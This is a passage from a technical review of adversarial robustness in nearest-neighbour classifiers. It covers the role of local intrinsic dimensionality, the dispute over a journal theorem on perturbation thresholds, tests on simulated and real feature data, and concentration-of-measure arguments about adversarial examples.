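An attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier is query-centric, because the classification depends on the query's own neighbour list. If the data lie evenly on a flat sheet of dimension ℓ around the query, Δ has the same distribution as when the target moves. Suppose the query moves a fraction δ of the way to the target. The ball around its new position that just reaches the target lies inside the corresponding ball around its old position, so only the original $k_x - 1$ closer points can still be closer than the target. Each of them lies in the smaller ball with probability $(1-\delta)^\ell$, the ratio of the two volumes, which is also the probability when the target moves. The two distributions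 can differ if the density changes noticeably over the distance between query and target.

### The dispute over the journal theorem

When Furon published the first version of the proof in 2020, it presented the distribution as a more precise form of the journal result. The 2022 revision goes further and argues that the distribution contradicts the journal paper's Theorem 2, in which a move slightly above the threshold is sufficient. Putting the threshold into the formula for $k_t = 1$ gives

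$$P(\text{success}) = \left(1-\frac{1}{k_x}\right)^{k_x-1},$$

which is 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 for $k_x = 100$. ℓ has cancelled, because the threshold is the value of δ at which $(1-\delta)^\ell$ equals $1/k_x$. A move exactly at the threshold therefore fails in 63% of cases, at LID 10 and at LID 1,000 alike. For $k_x = 100$ and $k_t = 10$ the success rate is about 46%.

If "rank" means a point's actual place in the list, Furon is right. The margin ε in the theorem does not change this. With ℓ = 50, a margin of 0.01 raises the success rate to only about 56%, and more data does not raise it further. No move short of the whole distance can guarantee first place, because another stored point may lie very close to the query.

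The 2016 report by Amsaleg and colleagues instead uses the expected rank of a fixed location. At the threshold, the power law reduces F from $k_x/n$ to $k_t/n$, so the expected rank falls from $k_x$ to $k_t$. There is no success rate to calculate, because the expected rank does not depend on which points the sample contains.

Furon's model gives nearly the same average. After a move at the threshold, each of the 99 points that were closer than the target has a 1/100 chance of still being closer, so on average 0.99 of them are. This average meets the 2016 condition of at most one, although all 99 are farther away than the target only about 37% of the time. An "expected rank" of 1 therefore means that the target's average place is about 2.

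The two set-ups also differ in their target, which is the actual hundredth neighbour in Furon's and a fixed location with an expected rank of 100 in the other. The actual rank of that location may be 90 or 110 in a given sample. This difference has little effect, since the chance that no point is closer after the move is 36.8% for the fixed location and 37.0% for the actual neighbour. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the difference between an expected and an actual final rank.

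Whether the criticism is correct therefore depends on what rank means in the journal theorem, and the evidence favours the expected rank. The 2016 theorem uses it explicitly, and the draft figure captions for the journal version express rank in terms of distribution functions. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same convention and shares a co-author, Sarah Erfani, with both the report and the journal article.

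Weerasinghe and colleagues summarise the journal result as an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a rank from k to 1, or from 1 to k. This is correct for expected ranks but not for actual neighbours, because in 63% of cases the smallest perturbation that brings the hundredth neighbour into first place is larger than the threshold. So Furon's objection probably does not refute the theorem, but it does rule out a natural misreading of it. In the revised paper, Furon's conclusion is also milder than the charge, and Furon describes the new proof as refining the journal result.

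An attacker who wants a reliable result can aim for a smaller expected number of closer points. To leave about c of them on average, where c may be a fraction, the target has to move

$$\delta = 1-\left(\frac{c}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell},$$

and it then reaches first place with probability close to $e^{-c}$. The journal threshold corresponds to c = 1. Taking c = 0.05 raises the success rate to 95%, and the required move grows from 0.37 to 0.53 at ℓ = 10, and from 0.09 to 0.14 at ℓ = 50. The looser 2016 threshold corresponds to c = 1/400 for the hundredth neighbour. If the data lie evenly around the query, it succeeds about 99.75% of the time, with a move of 0.19 at ℓ = 50.

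## Tests on simulated data and on real feature vectors

The theorems describe what happens as a data set grows without limit. Amsaleg and colleagues in 2016, and Furon in the alternative proof, compared them with finite data sets of between ten thousand and a billion points. These comparisons are worth detailing because, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues remark, researchers rarely check the assumptions behind geometric theories of adversarial examples. In each comparison, the experimenters find a query's nearest neighbours and calculate how far the query or the target would have to move. They don't attack a classifier, alter an image or use labels, so the results bear only on the claim about ranks.

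### Gaussian data of known dimension

Amsaleg and colleagues began with data of known LID. They drew points from a Gaussian distribution with d independent coordinates, which has an LID of d at every location. They used nine values of d from 2 to 1,000, and data sets of $10^4$ to $10^9$ points. For each of 100 queries, they recorded the smallest δ that made its thousandth-nearest neighbour its nearest, and averaged these values.

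The average δ fell as either d or n rose. At low and moderate d it was mostly below the 2016 threshold, $1-(2k)^{-2/\ell}$, so moving a query by the threshold amount was usually more than enough. The two curves crossed near d = 100, and in higher dimensions the queries had to move farther than the threshold.

In a companion test, Amsaleg and colleagues moved each query by exactly the threshold and recorded the target's new rank. The target reached first place at low and moderate d but not at high d, where its average rank worsened as d increased, although less steeply in the larger data sets. They attribute the gap between these results and the theorem to sample size, because the n at which the theorem takes effect grows with LID, while each curve in the simulation holds n fixed. They expect the observed δ to fall to the threshold once n is large enough.

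### Why δ falls more slowly than the threshold

The local power law is accurate only if ID_F(r), the dimension the data appear to have at distance r, is close to ℓ at the neighbours' distances. For Gaussian data, one can calculate how close the two are.

Take a query q drawn from the same Gaussian, so that its squared length is about d. In coordinate i, the squared difference between the query and a random data point has mean $1+q_i^2$ and variance $2+4q_i^2$. Summed over all coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2d and variance 6d. The distance itself is then roughly normal, with mean $\sqrt{2d}$ and standard deviation

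$$\frac{\sqrt{6d}}{2\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.87.$$

The standard deviation of the distances does not depend on d. For d = 1,000 the mean distance is 44.7, and nearly all the data lie between 42 and 47 units from the query.

In a data set of a million points, the thousandth neighbour sits at the 0.1% quantile, which is 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, or a distance of about 42.05. At that quantile the density of a normal variable, divided by its cumulative probability, is 3.37 divided by the standard deviation. The definition of ID_F then gives

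$$\mathrm{ID}_F(42.05) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} \approx 42.05 \times \frac{3.37}{0.866} \approx 164.$$

The data have 1,000 dimensions, but at the distance of the thousandth neighbour, the number of points within a radius grows with that radius as if the data had 164. This figure is about 90 with ten thousand points and about 230 with a billion. More than $10^{34}$ points would be needed to bring the thousandth neighbour close enough for ID_F to reach 500, according to a sharper approximation for the extreme tail. Amsaleg and colleagues are right that the gap closes as the sample grows, but no real data set will be large enough to close it at this dimension.

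The same formula explains the curve's shape. At a fixed quantile, the distance grows like $\sqrt{2d}$ while the density ratio stays the same, so ID_F grows roughly like $\sqrt{d}$. The required δ therefore falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, more slowly than the threshold, which falls as $1/d$.

Moving the query adds a further difficulty unrelated to ID_F. In high dimension, the query and the target lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre of the Gaussian cloud, so a query that moves 6% of the way to its target also ends up almost 6% closer to the centre. This brings it closer to the rest of the data too, including the points that must end up farther away than the target for the target to become its nearest neighbour.

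The table gives estimates for n = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000. The last two rows come from approximate Gaussian tail probabilities.

| | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ID_F at the thousandth neighbour | about 45 | about 160 |
| 2016 threshold | 0.141 | 0.015 |
| Journal threshold | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| δ needed if the target moves | about 0.12 | about 0.035 |
| δ needed if the query moves | about 0.19 | about 0.06 |

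At d = 1,000 the query has to move about four times as far as the 2016 threshold. If it moves only by the threshold, the target ranks about 250th instead of first. When the target moves, the δ needed drops only from about 0.035 with a million points to about 0.028 with a billion.

The required δ still falls as d rises, as Amsaleg and colleagues claimed, but at realistic sample sizes it falls more slowly than the formula predicts. A tenfold rise in d cuts δ to about a third. For high-dimensional data, putting the true dimension into the formula gives a perturbation that is several times too small.

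### Image descriptors and deep features in 2016

For the real data, Amsaleg and colleagues estimated each query's LID by maximum likelihood from 100 distances. Their largest collection held a billion SIFT descriptors. SIFT is a hand-designed method that summarises a small patch of an image as 128 numbers. For each of 10,000 queries, they computed the δ that makes the hundredth neighbour the nearest. This δ exceeded the 2016 threshold for only 22 queries.

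Furon's distribution, published later, provides a check on that number. If the LID of every query were known exactly, the 2016 threshold would fail for about 25 queries in 10,000. If the LID is estimated from the same hundred distances as δ, errors in the two partly cancel and the expected number is about 17. The observed 22 is consistent with either value, because chance alone would vary the count by four or five queries.

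This agreement covers only moderate LID. Aumüller and Ceccarello (2019), in *The Role of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality in Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Search*, used 100 neighbours to estimate an average LID of 21.9 and a median of 19.2 for a smaller collection of a million SIFT descriptors. At ℓ = 20 the threshold is 0.41, so the query moves two-fifths of the way to its target, which is not a small perturbation.

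To get data with higher LID, Amsaleg and colleagues used activations from deep networks. They passed labelled ImageNet photographs through a 19-layer convolutional network and kept 4,096 activations per image. The stored data were the 1,281,167 training images, and the queries were 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10 they used 9,408 activations per image, with 50,000 stored images and 10,000 queries. The LID estimates were much higher than for SIFT.

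On both collections, δ fell as the estimated LID rose, but more slowly than the threshold. The threshold curve ran through the middle of the points, and many queries therefore needed a larger move than should suffice under the theorem. Amsaleg and colleagues attribute this to n being too small, as they do for the simulations.

That reason is weaker here. In the simulations they compared δ with the true dimension, whereas here they compared it with an estimate computed from the available neighbours. For the Gaussian data with d = 1,000 and a million points, the estimator would return about 200, so the estimate already accounts for most of the difference between ID_F and ℓ. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) supports this, stating that no existing method was accurate when a local patch of the data held fewer points than its dimension.

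A more likely cause is the one that doubles the required perturbation in the Gaussian example. Features of similar images form clusters, and a query that moves from the outskirts of a cluster towards one of its members probably moves into a denser region. The theorem holds only in the limit where the query and target are so close that the density hardly changes between them. Furon later moved the target instead of the query, using features of the same two image collections, and the predicted δ was close to the observed one. This is consistent with the density explanation, but Furon used a different network, so the comparison is not conclusive.

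### Furon's six collections

Furon took three collections from the journal article by Amsaleg and colleagues and added three from a 2021 competition in approximate nearest-neighbour search.

| Collection | Content | Coordinates | Stored points | Queries | $k_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | deep features of photographs | 2,048 | 1.2 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR | deep features of small photographs | 2,048 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
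| BigANN | SIFT descriptors | 128 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 |
| DEEP | deep features of web images | 96 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 |
| MSTuring | web-search vectors | 100 | 1 billion | 100,000 | 100 |
| MSSPACEV | web-search vectors | 100 | 1 billion | 29,000 | 100 |

For every query, Furon found the $k_x$ nearest neighbours by exhaustive search, then used their distances to compute δ and to estimate ℓ with the Hill estimator. The estimates were often above 30 for ImageNet and CIFAR, and often below 5 for DEEP and the web-search vectors. DEEP, like ImageNet and CIFAR, consists of image features from a neural network, so deep features do not always have a high LID. The number of coordinates does not determine LID either. BigANN, with 128 coordinates, rarely had estimates below 5.

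Since each query has its own LID ℓ, the values of δ do not come from a single distribution. Furon therefore converts them all to a common LID of 10. This works because, under the model, $(1-\Delta)^{\ell}$ has the same Beta distribution whatever ℓ is. If a query with LID 40 needs δ = 0.1, the equivalent at LID 10 is $1-(0.9)^{4} \approx 0.34$. Furon then pools the converted values from all the queries in a collection and compares their distribution with the predicted one.

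The two distributions were very close on all six collections. The change in rank was from 100 to 10, 100 to 1, or 1,000 to 1, depending on the collection. The fit held even for BigANN and MSSPACEV, whose vectors contain only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Distances between such vectors can take only certain values, which violates Furon's assumption of a smooth distance distribution.

The fit is not a fully independent test, because the estimate of ℓ and the value of δ come from the same list of distances. If the distances are bunched together, the estimate is high and δ is small, whatever the cause. A downward trend in a plot of δ against estimated LID was therefore almost certain in advance. The match in the whole shape of the distribution is more informative, because it would fail if the distances around typical queries did not roughly follow a power law.

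Aumüller and Ceccarello ran four nearest-neighbour search programs on sets of queries with low, medium and high estimated LID. On a given collection, the programs took longer to reach the same accuracy in finding the true neighbours of high-LID queries. Search time is not calculated from the distances used to estimate LID, so this is independent evidence that LID measures how hard neighbours are to tell apart.

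Comparisons between collections were less reliable. Aumüller and Ceccarello could not conclude that LID alone explains why a program's speed differs between collections, and they suspect their LID estimates may not have been accurate enough.

### Where the Beta distribution fails

On the CIFAR and ImageNet features, the observed distribution was shifted by about 0.03 from the predicted one. This shift is small on the converted scale, where the median δ for bringing the thousandth neighbour into first place is about 0.52. Furon attributes it to the size of these collections, which are far smaller than the other four. Furon also cut the billion-point collections to a tenth and a hundredth of their size, measured the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, and found that convergence to the model was slow as size increased.

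The fit was also worse where the estimated LID was below 10, most visibly for DEEP, whose distribution had too many large values of δ. Furon attributes this to the Hill estimator. But the estimator's standard error is the same percentage of ℓ at every LID, so sampling noise alone should not make the fit worse at low values.

The model failed most clearly on DEEP, MSTuring and MSSPACEV when the target was to go from rank 100 to rank 1. Many queries needed a much larger δ than the model allows for. The model fitted these collections well when the target was rank 10, and the main comparison uses that target for them. The close fit on all six collections therefore includes a rank 1 target for only three of them.

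Furon's explanation is that some neighbourhoods mix two kinds of items. A web search may return a few documents that answer the query, followed by many that are near it only by chance. A collection of web images may hold near-copies of the query image. The distances of the matching items then follow a different distribution from the rest, which contradicts the assumption that all distances share a single distribution F. Furon calls this a supposition, since nobody checked which neighbours were true matches.

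Suppose a query photograph has a near-copy at distance 1, and its other 99 neighbours lie between about 8.6 and 10, as they would at LID 30. To bring the hundredth neighbour into first place, the attacker has to move it closer than the near-copy, which takes δ = 0.9. Without the copy, it would take about 0.15. Moving the neighbour to tenth place takes only about 0.08, and the copy makes little difference.

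The near-copy also distorts the LID estimate. Furon argues that the estimate is robust to a few matching items because it averages over all the distances. This is true if the matches are only a little closer than the other items, but a single copy at a tenth of the distance lowers the estimate from 30 to about 18. With ℓ = 18, the model predicts a median δ of 0.24, still far below 0.9. Near-copies therefore produce both low estimates and unexpectedly large values of δ, and probably account for some of the poor fit at low LID that Furon attributes to the estimator. The three collections that failed are also the three with the lowest estimates.

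## When a change of neighbour becomes a change of label

The LID theorems concern the order of a query's neighbours, not the label that a classifier returns. If an attacker makes a new point the query's nearest neighbour and that point has the same label as the query, a 1-NN classifier's answer does not change.

### The nearest point of another class

To change a 1-NN label, the attacker must make a stored point with a different label the query's nearest neighbour. The natural target is the closest such point. It has to overtake every nearer point, all of which share the query's label. If the target has rank $k_x$, the journal threshold for making it the nearest neighbour is $1-(1/k_x)^{1/\ell}$, which depends on the labels only through $k_x$. Where classes mix, the target may have rank 2 or 10, and at ℓ = 30 the formula gives a δ of 0.02 or 0.07.

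The opposite extreme is a query whose whole class lies closer to it than any image of another class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its 10 classes, so the nearest image of another class would have rank 5,001. Furon's LID estimates for deep features of CIFAR-10 are often above 30, and at ℓ = 30 the formula gives δ ≈ 0.25. The perturbation needed to reach rank 5,001 is therefore only about three times as large as the one needed to reach rank 10.

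However, the formula is least reliable at this extreme, because the power law would have to hold all the way out to the target. That distance takes in 10% of the data set instead of a small fixed number of points.

The two classes also have different distance distributions. The distribution F for the whole data set rises while the radius passes through the query's own class, stays flat across the gap, and rises again at the next class, so it is not a power law. An LID estimate from the nearest 1,000 points uses only the query's own class, so it gives no information about the width of the gap.

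Suppose the nearest neighbour is 10 units away. At ℓ = 30, the power law puts the 5,000th neighbour at about 13.3 units. δ is 0.25 if the next class begins just beyond that distance, and 0.67 if it begins at 30 units. For a class as well separated as in the second case, 0.25 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The formula is more reliable for a target of low rank, unless the neighbourhood mixes near-copies with unrelated items, as some of Furon's collections probably do.

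### The smallest move that changes a 1-NN label

These values of δ apply when the target moves towards the query, but someone attacking a classifier moves the query, and may move it in any direction.

Let T be the distance from the query to the nearest point of its own class, and X the distance to the nearest point of any other class. A move of length s changes each distance by at most s, so the label cannot change while 2s < X − T. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version of this rule for distances that a program learns from data. Dividing by X shows that the query must move at least

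$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{T}{X}\right)$$

of the distance to the nearest point of another class. This is half of Furon's Δ for bringing that point into first place. In the example with 5,000 images, the query has to cover at least an eighth of the distance, whatever direction it takes.

The bound can be tightened. The locations equally far from two stored points form a flat surface, and the query has to cross it to get closer to the other-class point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the query's distance to this surface, which is (X² − T²)/(2D) if the stored points are D apart. If the stored points lie in perpendicular directions from the query, the minimum in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.17.

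Wang, Liu and colleagues also show that the shortest move that changes the label need not be towards any stored point. For example, if the query is at (0, 0), a point of its own class is at (10, −1) and a point of another class is at (10, 2), moving straight towards the other-class point changes the label after about 2.5 units, while moving straight up changes it after 0.5.

To find the smallest move exactly, they take each stored point of another class and find the shortest move that brings the query closer to that point than to any point of the query's own class. Each comparison is a linear constraint on the move, so each search is a standard quadratic programme, solvable in polynomial time. With this method they found that a 1-NN classifier had a lower robust error than a convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

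Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, compared the straight-line attack with the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On nine two-class data sets, the attack's perturbation was on average 1.2 to 2.9 times as large. They measured size by the largest change in any coordinate, which accounts for part of the excess.

If the stored points lie on a flat sheet, an attacker gains nothing by moving an input perpendicular to the sheet, because the move adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves the neighbours in the same order. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the same effect for densely sampled curved surfaces, where the region closest to each stored point is elongated perpendicular to the surface. Extra ambient dimensions therefore do not make a 1-NN classifier easier to fool, whereas Haldar and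 colleagues proved that the vulnerability of certain networks depends on the dimension gap.

### Votes among several neighbours

With two classes and an odd k, the label changes when at least m = (k + 1)/2 of the k nearest points belong to the other class. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent condition, that the m-th nearest point of the other class is closer than the m-th nearest point of the query's own class. For k = 5, the attacker has to move the query until three points of the other class are closer to it than the third-nearest point of its own class.

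This helps the attacker in one way, because the third-nearest point is farther away than the nearest and so easier to displace. In the example with 5,000 images, the δ for each target falls from 0.25 to 0.22.

But a single move has to bring the query closer to all three targets at once. Moving towards one point barely changes the distance to points off to the side, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional neighbourhood are nearly perpendicular. If the three targets lie in perpendicular directions, the best route makes an equal angle with each, and the query approaches each one only 1/√3 as fast as it would by heading straight for it.

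If the points of the query's own class also lie at right angles to the route, the query has to move about 0.34 of the distance to the targets for k = 5, compared with 0.22 for k = 1. (The 0.22 is below 0.25 because the move also takes the query away from its own class.) Real targets belong to one class and probably lie on roughly the same side, so a vote should add less protection than this.

Finding the exact smallest move that changes the label is harder when several neighbours vote. Yang and colleagues count on the order of $n^k$ regions to search. Barceló and colleagues show that for Euclidean distance the search takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the exponent must grow with k under standard assumptions in complexity theory. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the problem is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method exists. For k = 1, general-purpose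 solvers still found exact answers within two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of points. In one case, changing 13 of the 784 pixels of a black-and-white MNIST digit switched its label from 4 to 9.

Guarantees that the label will not change take less computation. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* proves that the set of k neighbours stays the same while 2s is less than the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th distances. This certificate is weak at high LID. For k = 5 and ℓ = 30, the power law gives an average gap of 0.7% of the distance, which certifies moves of about 0.3%. The condition from Barceló and colleagues leads to a stronger certificate. The label also stays the same while 2s is less than the gap between the m-th distances for the two classes, which certifies moves of about 11% in the example.

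*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) studies classifiers that compare an input with representative points for each class. It gives algorithms for computing the exact smallest perturbation that changes the label and for finding lower bounds on its size. It reports the best deterministic Euclidean robustness guarantees on MNIST at the time.

### A theory that starts from labels

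Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how a k-NN classifier behaves as its training set grows. They consider two labels, 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that an input at x has label 1. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, returns 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2.

The robustness radius of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different label. The classifier's astuteness at radius r is the probability that a randomly drawn example gets the correct label and has a robustness radius of at least r. Robust accuracy is an estimate of astuteness.

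Their first theorem covers a fixed k. Wherever η is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1, the robustness radius shrinks to zero as n grows. To prove this, they choose many small separate balls within a short distance of x. Once n is large enough, each ball contains at least k training points, so no two centres share any of their k nearest neighbours. Each centre's k neighbours have some chance of all being labelled 0 and some chance of all being labelled 1. With enough balls, both almost certainly happen close to x.

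For example, let η = 0.9 and k = 5. Most of the five neighbours have the rarer label with probability 0.0086, so about 350 balls are enough to find one where this happens with 95% probability. Ordinary accuracy can still be high. If η is 0.9 everywhere, 1-NN is right 82% of the time in the limit, yet a vanishingly small move can change its answer at any point.

A change of neighbour cannot change the label where η, the probability of label 1 given the input, is exactly 0 or 1 throughout a neighbourhood. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that k-nearest neighbours with a fixed k is robust there, and *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports a similar result for 1-NN.

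Their second theorem restores robustness where labels overlap, by letting k grow at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{d\, n \log n}.$$

With such a k, the classifier's robustness approaches that of the Bayes classifier. An attacker picks a location after the training data are fixed, so they can look for one where the neighbours' labels are unrepresentative by chance. The average label therefore has to be close to its expected value in every ball of k points at once. The number of essentially different balls grows with the number of coordinates, which is why d appears.

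For the deep features of CIFAR-10, d = 2,048 and n = 50,000, so the required k is about 33,000, ignoring constant factors. That is two-thirds of the training set, and at least 28,000 of those neighbours would come from classes other than the query's. The data set would need about 400 million examples for the required k to fall to 1% of its size.

If the data lie on a flat sheet, one can replace d with the dimension of the sheet, because a ball intersects the sheet in a lower-dimensional ball. With d = 30 instead of 2,048, the expression is about 4,000, which is still most of the examples in a class. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call this k too high to use in practice and leave open whether robustness requires it.

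### Removing training points

They propose a modified 1-NN rule instead, which edits the training set:

1. For each training point, take a vote among a moderate number of its neighbours, and discard the vote if it is close to a tie.
2. Mark the point as reliable if the vote agrees with its label and all training points within distance r get the same vote.
3. Keep all reliable points, and as many others as possible, such that points with different labels are more than r apart.
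4. Run 1-NN on what is left.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri state that this rule has a robustness radius of nearly r in dense regions where the Bayes classifier is itself robust. Their argument seems to support only about half that radius. If two points with different labels are r apart and the rule has removed everything between them, the label changes at their midpoint, which is r/2 from each.

In the experiments, the modified rule withstood attacks of every size better than plain 1-NN on a two-dimensional toy problem and on a dataset with seven measurements per abalone. With 2,000 training images of the MNIST digits 1 and 7, each with 784 coordinates, it did slightly worse than 1-NN under small attacks and better under large ones.

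Yang and colleagues simplified the idea in a method called adversarial pruning. It keeps the largest set of training points in which differently labelled points are at least 2r apart, and trains any local classifier on that set. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the largest set efficiently. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but training on a smaller set with the same separation protects just as well, with only some loss of accuracy.

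They also argue that the goal should be the classifier with the highest astuteness at radius r, not the Bayes classifier. If the more likely label alternates in strips narrower than r, the Bayes classifier has an astuteness of zero, while a classifier that always gives the same answer may reach one half. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, prove that pruning followed by k-NN converges to the highest astuteness for any distribution, provided k/n tends to zero. So k = 1 is enough after pruning, and it is also enough without pruning if the classes are already more than 2r apart.

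On the nine data sets, pruning multiplied the average smallest perturbation by 1.2 to 4.7 for 1-NN and by 1.1 to 3.3 for 3-NN. Adversarial training, which adds attacked copies of the training points, usually made these classifiers less robust. The averages cover only test points that the classifier labels correctly, so they don't reflect any loss of accuracy from pruning. Yang and colleagues also reduced the image data to 25 coordinates first, and their results may not carry over to deep features.

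### Where LID enters

Pruning protects a test point only if a training point is close to it. If the nearest remaining point is at distance a, points with a different label are at least 2r − a away, and the gap rule guarantees a robustness radius of r − a. At high LID, a is not much smaller than the distances to all the other points, so the rule may guarantee no robustness even when the classes are well separated.

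How quickly plain 1-NN becomes robust on separated classes also depends on $\ell$. As the data set grows, X approaches the distance to the edge of the other class, while T shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/\ell}$. The table gives the largest move that the gap rule certifies, as a share of X. It assumes that the other class begins just beyond the query's own class and that the power law holds throughout that class. As the data set grows without limit, this share approaches 0.50.

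| LID | 5,000 points per class | 5 million points per class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

At ℓ = 30, it takes about a billion points per class for δ to reach even 0.25. Where labels overlap, the distances to both classes shrink together as data is added, so δ stays about the same and the robustness radius falls to zero. That limit is just as remote at ℓ = 30, where a thousand times more data shortens the radius by only a fifth, compared with three-quarters at ℓ = 5.

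Whether a nearest-neighbour classifier eventually becomes robust thus depends on the labels, and LID affects how much data it needs to become robust. A similar division appears in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), which derives the lowest excess error that any classifier can guarantee under attacks of size r. The paper assumes that the data fill a d-dimensional cube, so the LID is d wherever the density is continuous.

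The excess error has two parts. One depends on r and on how η behaves near the class boundary, and no amount of data removes it. The other shrinks as n grows, at a speed that depends on d. In a simple case, where η changes at a bounded rate and the probability of finding η within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t, the first part is proportional to r and the second to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving the second part takes about 11 times as much data when d = 5 and about 65,000 times when d = 30.

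## Arguments about classifiers of every kind

Amsaleg and colleagues conjectured that "the general trends should hold even for deep neural networks" and other classifiers, and they gave a reason but no proof.

The reason is that if some transformation links the original inputs to a suitable Euclidean space, the theorem applies in that space, and the reverse transformation carries the trend back to the inputs. They expect an argument like their lemma to work, though perhaps much more loosely, even if the original distance is not Euclidean and the target's class region is not convex. A 1-NN classifier gives each stored point a convex region, so a query moving straight towards the point enters that region once and stays there. If the region were not convex, the query could enter it and leave again.

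They did not show that such a transformation exists for any network, or say how much it may distort distances. If it stretches every distance by a factor between a and b, LID is the same in both spaces, but a relative perturbation of δ in the Euclidean space can become as much as (b/a)δ in the original one. For the hundredth neighbour at ℓ = 100, the journal threshold is about 0.05. With b/a = 20, the perturbation can then be as large as the whole distance to the neighbour, which makes the guarantee worthless.

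The other missing step concerns the classifier. The final layer of a typical network compares weighted sums of features, so its output does not depend on which stored example is nearest. Amsaleg and colleagues point out that, for any classifier that labels the target correctly, a large enough move straight towards the target must end in a region of the target's class. However, this only guarantees that some δ up to 1 is enough.

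Several theorems do apply to nearly any classifier. They make no use of LID and rest on concentration of measure.

### Spheres and error regions

In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that holds a non-negligible share of it. The surface of a sphere of radius 1 is the standard example. Take half of the surface and add every point within distance ε of it. In three dimensions, ε = 0.1 enlarges the half to about 55% of the surface. In d dimensions, the share still left out is at most

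$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

a known bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply to classifiers. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 0.1, it comes to about one point in seven million.

By an isoperimetric inequality, a set that covers half the sphere, when expanded by a given distance, covers at least as much of the sphere as a half-sphere expanded by the same distance. So if a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to some class, almost every point on the sphere lies within 0.1 of an input outside that class, however intricate the boundary is.

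Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that if a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point there to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most about

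$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.10. To double it, the model has to cut its error rate to about two in a million. In their experiment, a network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

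The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as covering even an optimal one. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres without error. The theorem also does not carry over directly to photographs or handwriting. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 units from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Images of digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie far out along the directions of greatest variation.

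*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a more general version of the argument. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data distribution concentrates strongly enough, as the uniform distribution on a cube does. Here an adversarial example is a perturbed input that the classifier gets wrong, judged by the perturbed input's own correct label. The argument expands the error region twice. Let α be the largest share of probability that can remain outside a set holding at least half the probability after the set is expanded by ε. If the error region has probability greater than α, expanding it by ε brings it to at least half, and expanding it by ε again leaves out at most α. On the sphere with 3,072 coordinates, the bound above gives about 0.052 for each expansion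 when the error region covers 1%, so 99% of all points lie within about 0.104 of an error.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that human vision does not behave this way. It has an error region, since readers sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, but tiny perturbations rarely fool people. This suggests that images do not concentrate in the way the theorem assumes.

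### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns random vectors into images. Each vector has m coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The generator is smooth in the sense that it stretches distances by at most a factor L. If no class holds more than half of the images, then for every classifier

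$$P(\text{a perturbation of length } \eta \text{ changes the label}) \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At η = 2L the probability is at least 83%. Scaling the images to the same average length as the random vectors gives a typical image a length of at least $\sqrt{m-1}$. With L = 1, the perturbation is then about 20% of the image's length for m = 100 and 2% for m = 10,000.

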